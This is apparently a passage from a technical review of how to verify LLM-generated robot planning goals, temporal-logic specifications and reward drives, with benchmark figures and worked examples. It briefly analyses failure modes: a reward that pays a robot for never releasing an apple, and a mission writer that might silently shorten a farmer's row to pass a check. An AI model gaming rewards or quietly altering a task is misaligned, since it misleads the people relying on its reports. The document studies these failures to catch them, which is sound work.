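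Rosa and colleagues ran 60 problems in each setting, with and without a worked example in the prompt. The problems came from Planetarium, from AutoPlanBench (a benchmark covering more domains) and from six sets written in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds numbers and durations. The main runs used GPT-4.1 mini as both writer and critic, and the appendix repeats them with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Each cell gives the percentage accepted, then the percentage that matched the reference structurally. A few runs lost one to four problems to timeouts.

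| Problems | Worked example | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | no | 50.0 / 20.0 | 100 / 81.4 | 100 / 76.7 |
| Planetarium | yes | 58.3 / 41.7 | 98.3 / 91.4 | 100 / 96.7 |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | no | 77.2 / 84.2 | 98.3 / 98.3 | 98.3 / 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | yes | 75.0 / 71.4 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | no | 41.7 / 56.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 93.2 / 61.0 |
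| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | yes | 48.3 / 65.0 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 66.7 |
| PDDL 2.1 | no | 50.0 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 6.7 | 93.3 / 25.0 |
| PDDL 2.1 | yes | 73.3 / 6.7 | 96.7 / 13.3 | 100 / 21.7 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, the pipeline accepted some problems that did not match their references and rejected some that did. On Planetarium without an example, 18 of the 30 problems it accepted did not match. On the three other AutoPlanBench domains, it rejected 11 matching problems in each run. A problem identical to its reference should be solvable, so most of these rejections probably came from the critic.

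Repair sometimes lowered the share of matching problems. In those same domains, the share fell from 66.7% to 56.7% during repair without an example (a net loss of six problems) and from 71.7% to 65.0% with one (a net loss of four). A mistaken objection from the critic would explain this, because it leads the writer to change something that was already right.

VAL made no measurable difference. In every run, the share of problems with a valid plan equalled the share the planner solved. This is unsurprising with established planners, but the check should matter more when a language model writes the plan itself.

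The gap between accepted and matching problems was widest for PDDL 2.1. With an example, the pipeline accepted 44 of GPT-4.1 mini's 60 problems, but only 4 matched. Typical faults were a missing metric or incomplete starting values. However, one discrepancy anywhere in the file causes a mismatch, and these problems have on average 23.4 initial facts and numerical values but only 1.6 goal facts. The low match rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the goal itself was wrong.

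### Why a failed match does not prove the goal wrong

In Opus 4.7's first run on Planetarium, all 60 of its problems were equivalent to their references under the Planetarium comparison, but only 46 matched them structurally. The other 14 described the right task in a different form.

The benchmark's conventions may account for many other mismatches. On the three other AutoPlanBench domains, a single worked example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 66.7% to 98.3%. The example shows which facts the reference's author tends to write down. GPT-5.5 probably lacked this information more than it misunderstood the descriptions. Opus 4.7 gained much less from the example. There is no equivalence check for these domains or for the PDDL 2.1 sets, so the results don't show how many of the remaining mismatches are real errors.

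Acceptance by the pipeline does not prove that a problem is correct, even with a newer model. The pipeline accepted all 59 problems that GPT-5.5 completed in its first Planetarium run, but four were not equivalent to their references.

A reference may also cover only one of several legitimate interpretations of a request, as with the farmer's request for CO2 readings. A goal written for another interpretation will then not match the reference.

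Where no equivalence check exists, Rosa and colleagues suggest testing whether plans transfer between the generated problem and the reference. In the apple example, the tester would first run the generated problem's plan and check the result against the reference goal. If the model forgot the green apple, this plan leaves it in the bowl and fails the check. The tester would then run the reference's plan and check the result against the generated goal, which can expose an added requirement, such as leaving the red apple in the gripper. The names must stay fixed throughout, or the mirror image may pass again. Passing both checks is good evidence that the goals match, but not proof, because other plans might satisfy one goal and not the other.

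### How far to trust a language-model critic

The critic is the only part of the pipeline that compares the problem with the person's words, so its reliability matters more than that of any other step. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, using the English description as the standard rather than the reference file:

| Critic's verdict | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
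| Accept | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Reject | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 7 | 24 |

The critic was right in 13 cases, or 54%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. The observed agreement is

p_o = (9 + 4) / 24 ≈ 0.542

A critic that gave 12 acceptances and 12 rejections at random would be expected to agree with the human judgments at this rate:

p_e = (12/24 × 17/24) + (12/24 × 7/24) = 0.5

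Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.542 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.08

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the critic did little better than chance in this sample.

In one wrong acceptance, the description asked for a planetary rover to collect a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The generated problem had the right goal but no metric, so the rover could have recharged any number of times. One wrong rejection involved a crate resting on another crate. The critic's objection was that the upper crate couldn't also be "clear", but in that domain "clear" means only that nothing is on top of the crate.

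The critic was prompted to accept when the automatic checks had passed, unless it could point to a concrete contradiction or omission. Even so, 8 of its 11 mistakes in the sample were rejections. A tester who feeds these mistaken objections back to the writer can make the mission worse.

Twenty-four cases are too few to measure the critic's reliability precisely. If we treat them as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 35% to 72%, which corresponds to a kappa between roughly −0.3 and 0.4. This rules out 90% agreement with people, but the critic could be anything from useless to moderately helpful.

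The sample was also stratified, meaning that the researchers selected cases from particular groups. They describe it as covering both classical and PDDL 2.1 problems, and the even split of verdicts suggests that they may have balanced acceptances and rejections too. If so, 54% doesn't estimate agreement across all the outputs. The results for each verdict are more informative. Of the accepted problems, 75% were faithful, but so were 67% of the rejected ones. If the critic accepted 90% of all outputs and these two shares stayed the same, agreement would rise to about 71% while kappa fell to about 0.05. A high agreement rate can therefore result mostly from accepting nearly every output.

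The audit covered only GPT-4.1 mini. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 runs used slightly different critic prompts, and almost every problem passed. The researchers report no audit of those verdicts, so before relying on a newer critic, a tester should try it on some goals with known errors, including a mirrored one.

### Ninety goals, half of them impossible to express

*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports much better results. It tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 90 goals, and every model translated 92 to 96% of them correctly. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the goals, more than half of which came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain files.

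The given domain could express 45 of the goals. The other 45 could not be expressed, and tested whether the model would say so. In a shooting game, for example, "Eliminate bot b1" was expressible, but "hide under a staircase" was not. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a goal for two of the inexpressible requests and wrongly declined one of the expressible ones. GPT-4.1, which scored lowest, wrote a goal for four inexpressible requests and wrongly declined two expressible ones. The published error counts imply that each model wrote at most two incorrect goals for expressible requests, so most of the errors were in deciding whether to write a goal.

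For a robot, writing a goal when it should have declined is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a person asks for the ripest apple on the right, but the domain cannot represent ripeness. A model that responds with `(on-right red-apple)` has guessed that the red apple is the ripest, and its goal will pass the first four checks.

Balyo and colleagues set a narrower task than Rosa and colleagues did, asking only for the goal. Their prompt included the domain file and a list of objects, and in their game-testing work the initial state comes directly from the game. In Rosa and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 mini also had to produce the objects, the initial state and any metric, and an error in any of them could prevent a match. A robot simulator can usually supply the objects and starting state, so the narrower task is often the more relevant one, and asking a model for anything more adds needless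 chances for error.

The prompt also allowed the models to decline and listed possible reasons: no suitable predicate in the domain, a missing object, or a request that was too ambiguous. Balyo and colleagues added this guidance after the models wrote goals for many inexpressible requests with an earlier version. They also found that asking for simple goals reduced errors, and that including the whole problem file lowered accuracy when the file was long. They give no figures for these changes.

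Their scoring was also more forgiving. When a goal differed from the reference, a PDDL expert decided whether it was still correct, so harmless differences in form did not count against the model. In the half of cases where the goal couldn't be expressed, any answer that said so counted as correct and nobody checked the explanation, so a program that always declined would have scored 50%.

"Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" was counted as an expressible request. A goal clause can require the 40,000 resources but not the speed, which needs a metric. A translation counted as correct in this test would therefore probably omit part of the request, and Rosa and colleagues judged a very similar omission in the rover problem unfaithful. "Fire the gun at least once, then reload it" was also counted as expressible, although specifying the order takes a separate temporal specification, not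 just a plain end state.

The two studies also tested different models. Balyo and colleagues chose each company's flagship and a faster alternative from 2025, while the weakest results in the other study came from a small model. The 92 to 96% is the better guide to whether a capable model can write a short goal or decline to, in a domain it has been given, and the match rates are better for judging whether it can reproduce a whole planning problem in someone else's form.

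### What the wrong goals contain

An overall error rate doesn't tell a tester where to look. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, examined the mistakes of 18 language models on household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The models are now old, but the types of error remain a useful checklist:

- **Intermediate steps treated as goals.** For a task called "Drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer among the final conditions. A planner given this goal would have to leave the freezer open.
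- **Word-by-word translation.** Asked to serve a meal, all the models put the chicken on the table, where the reference had it on a plate. People do say "put the chicken on the table", and expect a plate.
- **Missing spatial relations.** In a task about cleaning sneakers, every model left out the condition that the shoes should be on the floor.
- **Invented objects.** Some outputs named things that weren't in the scene.

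The domain check catches invented objects. The other three kinds of error can produce a valid, solvable goal, so only a comparison with the reference intent will reveal them.

The benchmark scores a goal by its individual conditions. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's conditions that the model included. The F1 score combines them:

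F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 69.6% but a precision of 21.7%, meaning that nearly four-fifths of its conditions were absent from the reference. Its F1 was 33.0%. A tester who looked only for missing conditions would have rated it much higher. F1 also gives partial credit, which can mislead when the goal is for a robot. If a goal places the red apple correctly but the green one on the wrong side, its precision, recall and F1 are all 50%, even though the resulting arrangement of the table is wrong.

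The reference goal often has to allow for many outcomes. If a BEHAVIOR task requires one apple in each of two jars, either apple may go in either jar. Li and colleagues expanded such goals into their concrete alternatives and found an average of more than 4,000 per task.

A later competition used the same framework with newly written test tasks. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team reached an F1 of 99.6% for goals on BEHAVIOR and 65.4% on VirtualHome, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special preparation, scored 85.4% and 37.8%. The winners had trained their models on answers that the competition's own evaluation program had scored and helped to correct, so the near-perfect BEHAVIOR result is stronger evidence that a model can learn one benchmark's conventions than that it would understand a new person's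 request.

The third-placed team traced many goal errors to ambiguous language. "Wash clothes", for instance, describes an activity and doesn't necessarily require the clothes to end up clean. The team wrote rules to make the model interpret instructions as the benchmark does, which is reasonable in a competition. On a real robot, the tester should find out whether the person giving the instruction would accept clothes that were still dirty after washing.

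## Checking the plan against a separately written specification

A goal such as "red apple on the right" describes only an end state. If a farmer wants a robot to measure a tree and then choose its next measurement based on the result, the steps matter too, so a tester has to check the whole plan. The tester can have a second model that hasn't seen the plan write a specification from the same request, and then test the plan against it, as in Zuzuárregui and Carpin's farm-robot planner.

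### Two documents from one request

The planner starts with the farmer's request and some context files, which list the robot's possible actions and give the field's boundary as GPS coordinates. Two separate instances of Claude Sonnet 4 receive this material. One writes the mission, an XML file with the structure of a behaviour tree. The other writes an LTL formula that any correct mission should satisfy. The system then takes five steps:

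1. It checks the syntax of both documents and returns any errors to the model that made them.
2. It compares how many tasks each instance found in the request. The numbers must agree.
3. Spot, a program for working with temporal logic, converts the formula into an automaton (a network of states and transitions) and generates example executions that satisfy it.
4. An arbiter reads these examples alongside the request and the context, and decides whether they match what the farmer meant. A person can do this job, but the experiments used GPT-5.
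5. SPIN, a model checker, searches all the executions that the mission allows for one that violates the formula.

If step 2 or 4 fails, the system asks for a new formula. If step 5 fails, it asks for a new mission. It allows ten retries in total for each request.

SPIN searches every branch of the mission. A simulated run with a cool tree doesn't test what the robot would do at a hot one, while SPIN examines both cases without anyone having to set them up.

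### The temperature formula

One request sends the robot to the northernmost tree to take its temperature. If the reading is below 30°C, the robot should then measure CO2, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. The model wrote this formula, in which X means "at the next step":

```
moveToNorthMostTree &
X( takeTempReading &
   X( (temp < 30  & X takeCO2Reading) |
      (temp >= 30 & X takeThermalPic) ) )
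```

The nested X operators fix what happens at each of four steps. The right-hand column shows one of the executions that Spot generated from the formula:

| Step | What the formula requires | Example execution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the northernmost tree | MoveToNorthMostTree |
| 2 | take the temperature | TakeTemperatureReading |
| 3 | the reading is either below 30 or not | lowTemp |
| 4 | measure CO2 if it is below 30, otherwise take a thermal picture | takeCO2Reading |

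An arbiter can compare the example with the request without knowing any logic. But this example covers only the cool tree. If the formula had wrongly required a second temperature reading at a hot tree, Spot could have produced the same four steps. The arbiter therefore needs at least one example for each possible path, and five yes-or-no conditions in a row can produce 32 paths.

The formula is also looser than the request in one way, because it places no limits on what happens after the fourth step. A robot that measured CO2 at a cool tree and then took a thermal picture would satisfy it. The formula is stricter than the request if a pause counts as a step, because a mission that paused to let the sensor settle before taking the temperature would then violate it, although the farmer would hardly object.

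### Results from 70 attempts

Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 requests five times each. Explicit requests used exact quantities, such as "less than 30°C", and implicit ones used vaguer words, such as "low". The last four requests came from farmers. A conflict means the arbiter rejected the formula or SPIN found a violation. A recovery means the system resolved the conflict by itself and produced the desired mission.

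| Requests | Successful attempts | Conflicts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 63 of 70 | 16 | 10 |

One request with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when it gave exact quantities, but in only two of five when the researchers worded it more vaguely. Many of the retries were needed because of mismatched brackets in the formulas, which the model always corrected within the limit.

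An attempt counted as successful if the three models agreed, SPIN verified the mission, and the mission satisfied the user's intent. The paper doesn't say who judged the last condition or what they compared the mission with. The system itself produces the evidence for the other two conditions, so without a written statement of what each user intended, it is hard to tell whether the 63 missions did what people wanted or only passed the system's own checks.

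One result suggests that the software's verdict was not the whole test. The reworded request with nested conditions failed three times but produced only two conflicts, so in at least one failed attempt, either the system never reached the arbiter or someone decided that a verified mission was wrong.

The farmers' perfect score is little evidence of the check's value, because neither the arbiter nor SPIN rejected anything in those 20 attempts. The requests contained no conditions, and the researchers had chosen them to suit the robot's abilities. The result shows that the model could write plausible missions of this kind, though five successes out of five still leave the true success rate uncertain. To find out whether the check catches mistakes, a tester would have to plant some, for example by deleting a step, swapping two trees or reversing a "less than" sign, and count how many SPIN reports.

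### What agreement between two models proves

Zuzuárregui and Carpin use separate instances of the same model to write the mission and the formula, in order to reduce bias. This stops one document from influencing the other, but because the instances share a model, they may misread a sentence in the same way. Suppose a farmer asks for a photograph wherever the CO2 reading is "low". If both instances take this to mean below 400 parts per million, SPIN will confirm that the mission satisfies the formula, even if the farmer meant below 350.

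A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and each writer chooses the wrong one with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they always err together. Then:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

P(both right) = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Both right | Chance that an agreed reading is wrong |
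|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |

If the two writers make errors independently, agreement between them reduces the chance of a misreading from 20% to 6%, but the chance stays at 20% if their errors are perfectly correlated. Zuzuárregui and Carpin don't report a correlation for their system. A tester could estimate it by giving both writers a set of requests with known intents and counting how often both misread the same request.

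The arbiter comes from a different company for this reason, and it probably shares fewer errors with Claude than a second Claude would. It did reject one interpretation of the request about CO2 readings at two neighbouring trees. But the arbiter gets the same request and context files as the writers, so if the farmer never said what "low" means, the arbiter lacks that information too.

### Choosing which document to rewrite

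When a mission violates a formula, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. The planner assumes that the formula is at fault until the arbiter has approved it, and that the mission is at fault afterwards. Zuzuárregui and Carpin adopted this fixed rule because the two writers could otherwise keep changing their answers without settling on one. They report that the first assumption generally held in their experiments, but acknowledge that the arbiter could also be mistaken.

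The rule weakens the independence of the two documents. If the task counts differ, the system keeps the mission and asks for new formulas until one matches. In the example above, with independent errors, rewriting only the formula until its reading matched the mission's would leave 20% of the agreed missions wrong, the same as with no check. The real effect should be smaller, because matching a task count is much easier than matching a whole reading, and the arbiter still has to approve the result. Even so, agreement on the first attempt is better evidence than agreement on the eighth. The researchers let the writers share only the count because they found that exchanging any more information introduced too much bias.

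After the arbiter approves a formula, the system rewrites the mission until it fits that formula, so the robot follows whichever interpretation the arbiter accepted.

An arbiter who sees only permitted executions will have trouble noticing that a formula is too strict. Suppose the apples may be moved in any order, but the formula requires the red one to go first. In every example, the robot moves the red apple and then the green one, which is acceptable, so the arbiter approves the formula. SPIN then rejects a correct mission that starts with the green apple, and the system prompts the model to fix it. To avoid this, the tester can also negate the formula and use Spot to generate some forbidden executions, which gives the arbiter a chance to see "green first" among them and object.

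### Formulas that let wrong plans through

A formula that is too weak is harder to notice, because it causes no conflict. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, give this translation of the request "Heat water, add tea, serve":

```
F heat_water & F add_tea & F serve
```

The formula requires each action to happen at some point, so all six possible orders satisfy it, including those in which the robot serves the tea before heating the water. A version that fixes the order needs "until":

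```
(!add_tea U heat_water) & (!serve U add_tea) & F serve
```

Similar faults appear in Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*. They use signal temporal logic, which extends LTL with time limits and numerical quantities. In one test, a driverless school bus had to visit three pick-up points and return to its starting point, all within 30 minutes. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both expressed the return as "at some time during the 30 minutes, be at the start". The bus is at the start when the mission begins, so it satisfies this requirement immediately and never has to come back. A correct formula can require a visit to the start after each pick-up point (time limits omitted):

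```
F(g1 & F start) & F(g2 & F start) & F(g3 & F start)
```

A single return after the last pick-up satisfies all three parts, whatever order the bus takes.

The models also added requirements. Llama 4 required the bus to visit the points in numerical order, although any order was acceptable. ChatGPT-4o's formula kept the bus out of a construction zone for the first 13 minutes, even though work was not due to start there until the next day and the model described the zone as safe to cross in its accompanying explanation.

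With a reference formula written from the reference intent, a tester can look for both kinds of fault in an LTL specification. The tester asks Spot for an execution that satisfies one of these combinations:

```
generated & !reference     (too weak: allows something it should forbid)
!generated & reference     (too strict: forbids something it should allow)
```

For the tea, the upper combination has a solution such as "serve, heat water, add tea". If neither combination has a solution, the two formulas are equivalent. Both formulas must use the same names for the same actions.

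### The 300-foot row

The farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, probably in the request "Plant 300 feet long bean, skip one row, plant Chinese bittermelon". If so, the overrun got past two writers, an arbiter and a model checker in all five attempts without producing a conflict.

In ordinary LTL, the missing requirement is `G inside_field` (the robot is always inside the field). The planner doesn't allow "always" because it accepts only co-safe formulas. A formula is co-safe if every execution that satisfies it does so within a finite number of steps, whatever happens later. "Eventually plant the row" is co-safe because nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the planting, but a robot that has stayed inside the field for an hour could still leave, so "always stay inside" is not. The restriction suits missions that end, and it lets Spot produce finite examples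 for the arbiter.

The planner's co-safe formulas may still contain "and", "or", "next", "eventually" and "until", along with the negation of single facts. That is enough to keep the robot inside for the length of the mission:

```
inside_field U (inside_field & mission_done)
```

The second `inside_field` is necessary because "until" stops enforcing its left-hand side once the right-hand side becomes true. And `mission_done` should mean that the robot has parked, not just that it has planted the last seed, or the formula won't cover the drive home.

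Suppose the row runs along the longer side of the field and starts y feet from the edge. It ends at y + 300, so staying inside requires

y ≥ 0 and y + 300 ≤ 285

The second condition gives y ≤ −15, which contradicts the first, so the row won't fit no matter where it starts. SPIN can detect this only if its model of the mission includes the robot's position. If "plant a row" is a single step without coordinates, nothing in the model can make `inside_field` false. For a straight row in a rectangular field, checking the two ends is enough, but in an L-shaped field the robot could leave and re-enter between them.

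Adding the boundary creates another problem, because the system sends SPIN's error message to the model that writes missions, not to the farmer. The field's diagonal is √(285² + 275²), or about 396 feet, so a 300-foot row fits at an angle. To satisfy the formula, the model might plant beans diagonally across everything else in the field, or shorten the row without telling anyone. The specification therefore has to fix the row's length and direction as well as the boundary. No mission can then satisfy it, so the system runs out of retries, and someone should then call the farmer.

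The farmer never mentioned the boundary, so a model writing a specification from the farmer's words may leave it out. Zuzuárregui and Carpin see a need for constraints that could apply to every mission. An engineer can write the boundary constraint once, from the GPS coordinates, so that it doesn't depend on how a model reads a request.

### Checking whether the robot can carry out the plan

Other systems could stop the 300-foot row without a specification of what the farmer wants, because they check each action against a map. *SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for outdoor robots with incomplete maps. Its validator applies three kinds of constraint. Syntax constraints require each action to have the right type of argument, and reachability constraints require the current map to contain a path to the destination. Exploration constraints apply beyond the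 map, where the validator looks for a clear route towards the goal and stops the robot if it meets an obstacle. These checks matter because the language model tends to invent destinations and connections between places, and they made more difference as the researchers removed more of the map.

SPINE completed 94.3% of its simulated missions. The failures all came from one request, in which the user reported that communications were down and asked why. The robot had several communication towers to inspect, but it declared the mission complete after finding damage at the first one. Every action in that plan was valid, so catching the mistake requires a rule such as "don't answer until you have inspected every tower", but the request doesn't mention towers.

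*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeBot, which checks programs that a language model writes in a small robot language. A compiler looks for invalid symbols, wrong numbers of arguments and missing prerequisites, such as starting the mapping software before a navigation command. During execution, VeBot also compares each instruction with the latest map. For example, it rejects an order to drive forward three metres if there is less than two metres of free space ahead. If a destination lies in unmapped territory, the robot first drives to the nearest point it knows it can reach, updates the map and checks again.

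VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated tasks with each of five language models, while three alternative methods stayed below 60%. However, a task counted as successful if the program ran without errors, collisions or planning failures. Seven of the tasks were deliberately vague, such as "I am thirsty", and a robot that responded to that request by fetching a book would have passed if it avoided those failures.

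Choi and colleagues check feasibility before planning. For each part of a formula, their filter calculates a backward reachable tube, which is the set of starting states from which the robot can reach its target in time while obeying the constraints, despite disturbances such as wind. If the robot starts outside the tube, that part is impossible, and a language model can explain the problem to the person who gave the command.

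In the school-bus test, one pick-up point could not be reached because a school zone was closed until 9 a.m. ChatGPT-4o classified the mission as feasible, and the other two models gave inconclusive answers. The filter correctly rejected all three translations, though the test covered only one scenario.

The filter can also accept impossible missions and reject possible ones. Because it examines the parts separately, it may accept two destinations that the robot can reach individually but not within the same half hour. To simplify a formula, it can replace "stay out of the zone until you reach the goal" with "stay out of the zone throughout", which may rule out a possible mission. It also doesn't check whether the formula matches the request. With the school zone open, it could have approved the bus missions that never required a return.

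### Voting on formulas and reviewing steps

In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues try to make the formula itself more reliable. A language model explains and paraphrases a command in 20 ways, and a second, specially trained model writes 10 formulas for each paraphrase. The software library Spot groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, and the system uses a formula from the largest group. On drone-navigation commands, this raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0%.

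Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting can give high confidence when a model is right more than half the time. This holds if the errors are independent. If each formula had an independent 88.4% chance of being right, a majority of 200 would almost never be wrong. The remaining 2% suggests that errors cluster on particular commands, for which the model favours the same wrong formula.

Voting can also hide a real ambiguity. In the paper's example, the command is "If you visit A, then in the next step you should visit B". One paraphrase turns this into an instruction to visit both places, and it is rightly rejected by majority vote. But SELP would also discard a legitimate minority interpretation, for example if 110 formulas had the robot take two measurements at each tree and 90 had it take one.

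The drone test could not reveal this problem. Wu and colleagues generated the formulas first and then used language models to phrase them in English, so every command had one correct formula from the start. A tester who uses voting on real requests should record the size of each group and ask the person what they meant when the second-largest group is substantial.

SELP then prevents its planner from choosing any action that would make the formula impossible to satisfy. This makes the plan follow the formula but leaves no separate reading of the request to compare it with, so a wrong formula produces a wrong plan without any conflict between the two.

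In VerifyLLM, a system by Grigorev and colleagues, a language model reviews each step of a plan together with its neighbours and can move, delete or insert actions. In one example, a plan for making tea includes pouring the tea twice but never adding tea leaves. The model removes the repeated step and inserts one for adding a tea bag.

With Claude as the reviewer, the average number of order errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47. The system also translates the task into an LTL formula and gives the reviewer the facts named in it, but order errors fell to 9.80 even without this step. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the model's general knowledge of how people do household tasks. The number of missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17.

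The count of order errors is also a rough measure. It compares a plan with a single reference, position by position, so one extra action at the beginning can shift every later step and make it count as an error. Harmless changes of order also count as errors. The drop shows that the reviewed plans were closer to the reference, but not how many real mistakes the review corrected.

### Letting a person inspect the specification

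LIMP, one of the systems in Quartey's dissertation, translates an instruction into explicit task constraints and a map of the places and objects the instruction refers to, then plans from these. A person can inspect both to see how the robot has interpreted the instruction. That person may know things that no model could work out from the request, such as what counts as a "low" reading or which trees matter.

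Few farmers can read temporal logic, but the example executions in Zuzuárregui and Carpin's planner are easier to follow than a formula. The planner also allows a person to take the arbiter's place. A tester could show the farmer one execution for each branch and a few that the formula forbids. For missions that depend on distance, a drawing is better still. "Plant 300 feet" looks the same in the request and in the example, but a map of the field would show the row extending 15 feet past the boundary.

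## Testing generated reward functions and success conditions

A person can read a plan step by step and a model checker can search it, but a drive or reward function only returns a number. It can run without error and still give its best value to the wrong state. Success conditions, which decide whether a simulated run counts as successful, can fail in the same way. To check either, a tester needs states for which the correct result is already known from the reference intent.

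### What a drive has to get right

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues ask their model for continuous drives that are zero only at the goal. If D(s) is the drive's value in state s, and G is the set of states that meet the goal, the most important check is:

D(s) = 0 if and only if s is in G

The robot can stop before it has finished if the drive is zero somewhere outside G, and it may keep working after it has finished if the drive is positive somewhere inside G.

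To check that the drive grows with distance, the tester can move one object towards its target in small steps and record the drive's value, which should never rise. Most missions have several drives, so the tester also has to check that they don't conflict in a finished state and that their weights don't make the robot favour the wrong one. These checks don't need a physics simulation, and a few hand-made states, some acceptable and some not, will expose many faults in seconds.

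### The four apple drives

For the apple task, the system produced two drives for grasping and two for placing:

```
grasp_red   = |gripper - 1| + |x_hand - x_red|   + |y_hand - y_red|
place_red   = max(0, 0.5 - x_red)
grasp_green = |gripper - 1| + |x_hand - x_green| + |y_hand - y_green|
place_green = max(0, x_green - 0.5)
```

The weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, from top to bottom. The variable `gripper` is 1 when the robot is holding an object and, in the examples below, 0 when it is not. Each difference in the grasping drives needs an absolute value, because errors could otherwise cancel. For example, an empty gripper would contribute −1 and a hand 0.5 too far along both axes would contribute +1, so the drive would be zero even though the robot was holding nothing.

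The table gives the drives' values in six states. The hand and both apples are at y = 0.5 throughout.

| State | grasp_red | place_red | grasp_green | place_green | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: red at x = 0.2, green at 0.8, empty hand at 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| Finished: red at 0.8, green at 0.2, empty hand at 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| As finished, but the hand still holds the green apple | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
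| As finished, but the red apple is on the floor under the table | 1.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| As finished, but the red apple is on the midline | 1.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Red on the midline, green held directly above it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the finished state both placing drives are zero, but each grasping drive is at least 1 because the gripper is empty. A test that required all four drives to be zero would reject every correct arrangement. It could accept only states like the one in the last row, where both apples are at the same spot on the midline and the gripper is holding something.

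Using only the placing drives as the test fixes that problem, but this test accepts the last four states as well as the finished one. The state with the apple on the floor is the hardest to exclude. The drives have no height term, and all four values are exactly the same as in the finished state, so no change of threshold or weight can separate the two. The function needs another input, such as the apple's height or its contact with the table.

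The placing drive accepts an apple on the midline because no continuous function can be zero at every point above 0.5 and positive at 0.5 itself. Adding a margin solves this in practice. If the apple's radius is 0.05, `max(0, 0.55 - x_red)` is zero only when the whole apple is on the right half. The person should decide whether an apple may overlap the line.

The grasping drives also fail the test of whether a drive grows with distance from the goal. Suppose the red apple is at x = 0.2 and the empty hand is at x = 0.8, next to the green apple. The drive for grasping the red apple is 1.6. Moving the hand to the red apple reduces the drive by 0.6, but picking up the green apple reduces it by 1.0, because the `gripper` variable records only whether the robot is holding something and not which object it is.

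### Weights and combined rewards

The effect of these faults depends on how the robot combines its drives. Suppose a learning robot's reward at each step is the fall in the weighted sum. Over a whole run, the rewards add up to the starting value minus the final value. Finishing correctly earns 1.40 − 0.92 = 0.48, while keeping hold of the green apple earns 1.40 − 0.12 = 1.28, so the robot would learn not to let go. A tester can catch this by writing out one good run and one bad run by hand and comparing their total rewards.

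A robot could also attend to whichever weighted drive is largest. At the start, that is the drive for grasping the green apple (0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78), so the robot would begin with the green apple, although the description puts the red one first. This drive is still the largest in the finished state, so the robot would pick the green apple up again. The robot would start with the wrong apple because Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues define a weight as a goal's priority, but their prompt assigns higher weights to later steps.

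Their robot may follow neither rule. They don't explain how it combines the drives, or when a satisfied drive stops counting. The drives feed into e-MDB, a control architecture that *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. In e-MDB, reaching a goal lowers one or more drives. An active goal and the robot's perceptions together activate a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and the robot follows the most active policy. Here, "red apple in hand" can be a useful intermediate goal even though it is false at the end. The tester still has to run the complete system to see whether the robot leaves the apples alone once they are in place, and should judge completion by a separate test.

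### One expert's labels and one robot task

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues had an expert label the generated end states and drives as valid or invalid. The expert considered whether the end states would together let the robot achieve the purpose, whether the weights were appropriate, and whether each drive was correct Python that fell or reached zero only under the right conditions.

The end states generated from the researchers' own ideal descriptions were valid for all three purposes. Descriptions produced in dialogue with a person led to valid end states more often than those the model wrote alone, so the researchers used only the dialogue descriptions to evaluate the drives. The drives for sorting cylinders into baskets did very well, but those for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. If we treat the 15 as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid stacking drives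 is about 36% to 80%.

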